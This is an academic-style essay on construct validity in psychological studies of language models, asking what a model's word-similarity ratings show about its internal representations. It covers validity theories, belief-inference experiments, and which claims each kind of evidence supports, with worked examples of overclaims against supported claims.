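Psychologists have long asked whether tests of intelligence and personality have construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines this as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is intended to measure. Nobody can observe that phenomenon, or construct, directly. Here the construct is the model's internal semantic representation, and the test is the rating.

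*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two core requirements of construct validity. A measure should agree with other measures of the same construct (convergent validity) and agree less with measures of different ones (discriminant validity). Suppose a model's similarity ratings correlate at 0.8 with its forced choices about similarity, but also at 0.8 with its ratings of how strongly the words are associated. The similarity ratings then measure some general relatedness, and calling them similarity ratings is a mistake. Martorell and Bianchi's self-ratings had this weakness, since a rating of interest matched the interest probe hardly better than it matched the other probes.

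One pair of words can't meet these requirements. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls single-item measures "psychometrically indefensible" for complex constructs. It recommends rewording a test several ways without changing its meaning, and treats systematic differences in the results as a sign that the model is retrieving answers from its training data. But the model could equally be sensitive to wording for other reasons. Retrieval seems an unlikely cause of the variation in *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), for example, where Gemma 3 scored research papers. The correlation between its scores and the reference scores ranged from 0.176 to 0.279 across prompts with the same meaning.

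Psychologists disagree about what makes a test valid in the first place. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts:

| Account | A test is valid if |
|---|---|
| Nomological (Cronbach and Meehl) | its results relate to other measures as a theory of the construct predicts |
| Inferential (Messick, Kane) | evidence supports the way people interpret and use the scores |
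| Causal (Borsboom) | the construct exists, and differences in it cause differences in the scores |

Freiesleben prefers the nomological account for abilities such as reasoning. The causal account requires reasoning to exist as a single thing inside a model, and it is unclear what that would mean. The nomological account avoids this assumption by defining reasoning through a network of predicted relations. It is also easy to test a model on many more tasks to check those relations.

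This is a sensible choice for reasoning, but it doesn't carry over to claims about hidden states. Saying that the 6 reflects an internal representation implies that something exists inside the model and affects the rating. That claim has to meet the standard of the causal account, and correlations alone aren't enough. A researcher who wants only to say that a model is good at judging similarity can use the nomological account without examining the model's internals.

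### The case for judging by behaviour alone

Some philosophers would say that nothing more is needed. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes interpretationism, the view that a system has a belief if we can successfully interpret its behaviour as that of something with that belief. In its pure form, the view risks implying that thermometers have beliefs. Defenders such as Daniel Dennett therefore add that attributing beliefs to a system must explain its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact does.

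Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into a test. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, 16 prompts asked about the same unknown fact in different ways, including as a probability, a decision and a bet. The researchers then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula is

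logit P(yes) = a + b · logit(z)

where logit(z) is the logarithm of z / (1 − z), and a and b describe how the model responds to that prompt. With a = 0 and b = 2, a belief of 0.8 gives a "yes" 94% of the time, and a belief of 0.5 gives one half the time.

For the most capable models, a single number, the belief inferred from some answers, put the other answers in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, where chance would give 50%. No single number could do this if the answers had nothing in common. Adding a second number didn't improve the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive power that all the other answers gave together, which is the most encouraging result for anyone who uses ratings. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary.

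This is a good defence of ratings as predictors of behaviour. A researcher could copy the design for word meaning and test whether the 6 predicts the model's forced choices, its reversed ratings and its paraphrases. But all 16 prompts asked for an explicit judgment or decision about a described case, so the results don't show what the model does when it isn't asked for one. Smolin and Wilder also acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models have beliefs.

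*Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) also favours judging models by their behaviour, but by how they use language rather than by their explicit judgments about it. Children speak long before they can say whether a sentence is grammatical, so people can be competent in a language without being able to make such judgments. On this view, a rating is a poor behaviour to judge a model by, and a low rating is weak evidence about whether the model can use the word *shore*.

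Interpretationism may be right about belief, where it is hard to say what there is to find beyond patterns of behavior. But behavior alone cannot settle claims about hidden states, because two models could behave identically while one compares the words' hidden states and the other recalls a fact about synonyms.

### From evidence to claim

The table gives the most that each kind of evidence supports when the researcher has done the check properly.

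| Evidence | What one may claim | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A rating alone | The model gives this answer to this question on this scale | Whether another wording would change the answer |
| Ratings stable across wordings and scales | The model has a consistent way of rating these pairs | Whether the consistency comes from meaning, stored facts or habit |
| Agreement with people on unpublished pairs | The model can predict how people rate words, which is evaluative proficiency | How it does so |
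| Agreement with word probabilities | A similar pattern appears in ordinary text, when nobody asks for a judgment | Whether both patterns have the same source |
| Agreement with hidden states | The hidden states carry information that matches the ratings | Whether the model uses that information |
| Predicted changes after an intervention, with controls | The rating depends on that information in this model and this task | Whether the model uses it in other tasks |

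Each part of a claim needs its own evidence, because evidence for the claim in one row doesn't establish the claims in the others. An intervention can show what a rating depends on even if the rating differs from people's, and close agreement with people's ratings is not evidence that the model's ratings are stable.

Evidence is also easy to put in the wrong row. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, recommends recording the surprisal (negative log probability) of every point on a rating scale. For *coast* and *shore*, the surprisal is 0.41 for a 6, 1.41 for a 7 and 2.41 for a 5. Katz presents such curves as a way to study a model's representations without relying on generated text. A curve contains more information than a single digit, but it is still a prompted measure, like an expected rating, so it can't serve as the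 independent check that word probabilities in ordinary text provide.

#### A high rating

Suppose a chat model's expected rating for *coast* and *shore* is 6.155. Suppose also that rewording the question eight ways barely changes the order of 200 unpublished word pairs, that the ratings correlate at 0.75 with new human ratings, and that nobody has examined the model's hidden states.

- Overclaim: "The model represents *coast* and *shore* as nearly the same in meaning."
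- Supported: "The model consistently rates *coast* and *shore* as close in meaning, and its ratings of unpublished pairs agree well with people's."

The supported claim is still worth publishing. It is enough for a psychologist who needs ratings to choose words for an experiment. To get closer to supporting the other claim, the researcher would need to intervene on the hidden states and gather evidence from tasks other than rating.

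#### A low rating

Now suppose a small chat model gives the same pair an expected rating of 2.1. But in the replacement test on ordinary sentences, the model's predictions change little when *shore* replaces *coast* and a lot when *lawyer* does.

- Overclaim: "The model has no representation of the similarity between *coast* and *shore*."
- Supported: "The model rated *coast* and *shore* as dissimilar, although its predictions in ordinary text changed little when one word replaced the other."

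Writing that the model knows the words are similar but can't express it would also be an overclaim, because opposites can pass the replacement test too. If the researcher had only the rating of 2.1, the researcher would have to end the sentence after "dissimilar".

### What is possible with a closed model

A researcher can test stability and agreement with people as thoroughly on a closed model as on an open one, but usually can't get the closed model's word probabilities for ordinary text. A partial substitute is to observe how the model uses the words in tasks that aren't about their similarity. For example, the researcher could ask it to paraphrase a hundred sentences containing *coast* and count how often it uses *shore* instead. If words in higher-rated pairs also replace each other more often, the ratings predict some of the model's behavior outside rating tasks.

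Smolin and Wilder's method needs only a model's answers, so they could include closed models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. But in two open models, they found that when a model reasoned before giving a probability, about half the variation between its answers to the same case depended on which reasoning it happened to write. This is another reason to collect many separate runs from a closed model that reasons before it answers.

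Outsiders can't record or change a closed model's hidden states, but they can do both with an open model. Schiekiera and colleagues found a close match between open models, which makes it plausible that a closed model organises common nouns in much the same way. The match doesn't show that the closed model uses that organisation to produce its ratings. Outsiders can say only that, across the tasks they tried, the closed model behaves as if *coast* were closer in meaning to *shore* than to *lawyer*.
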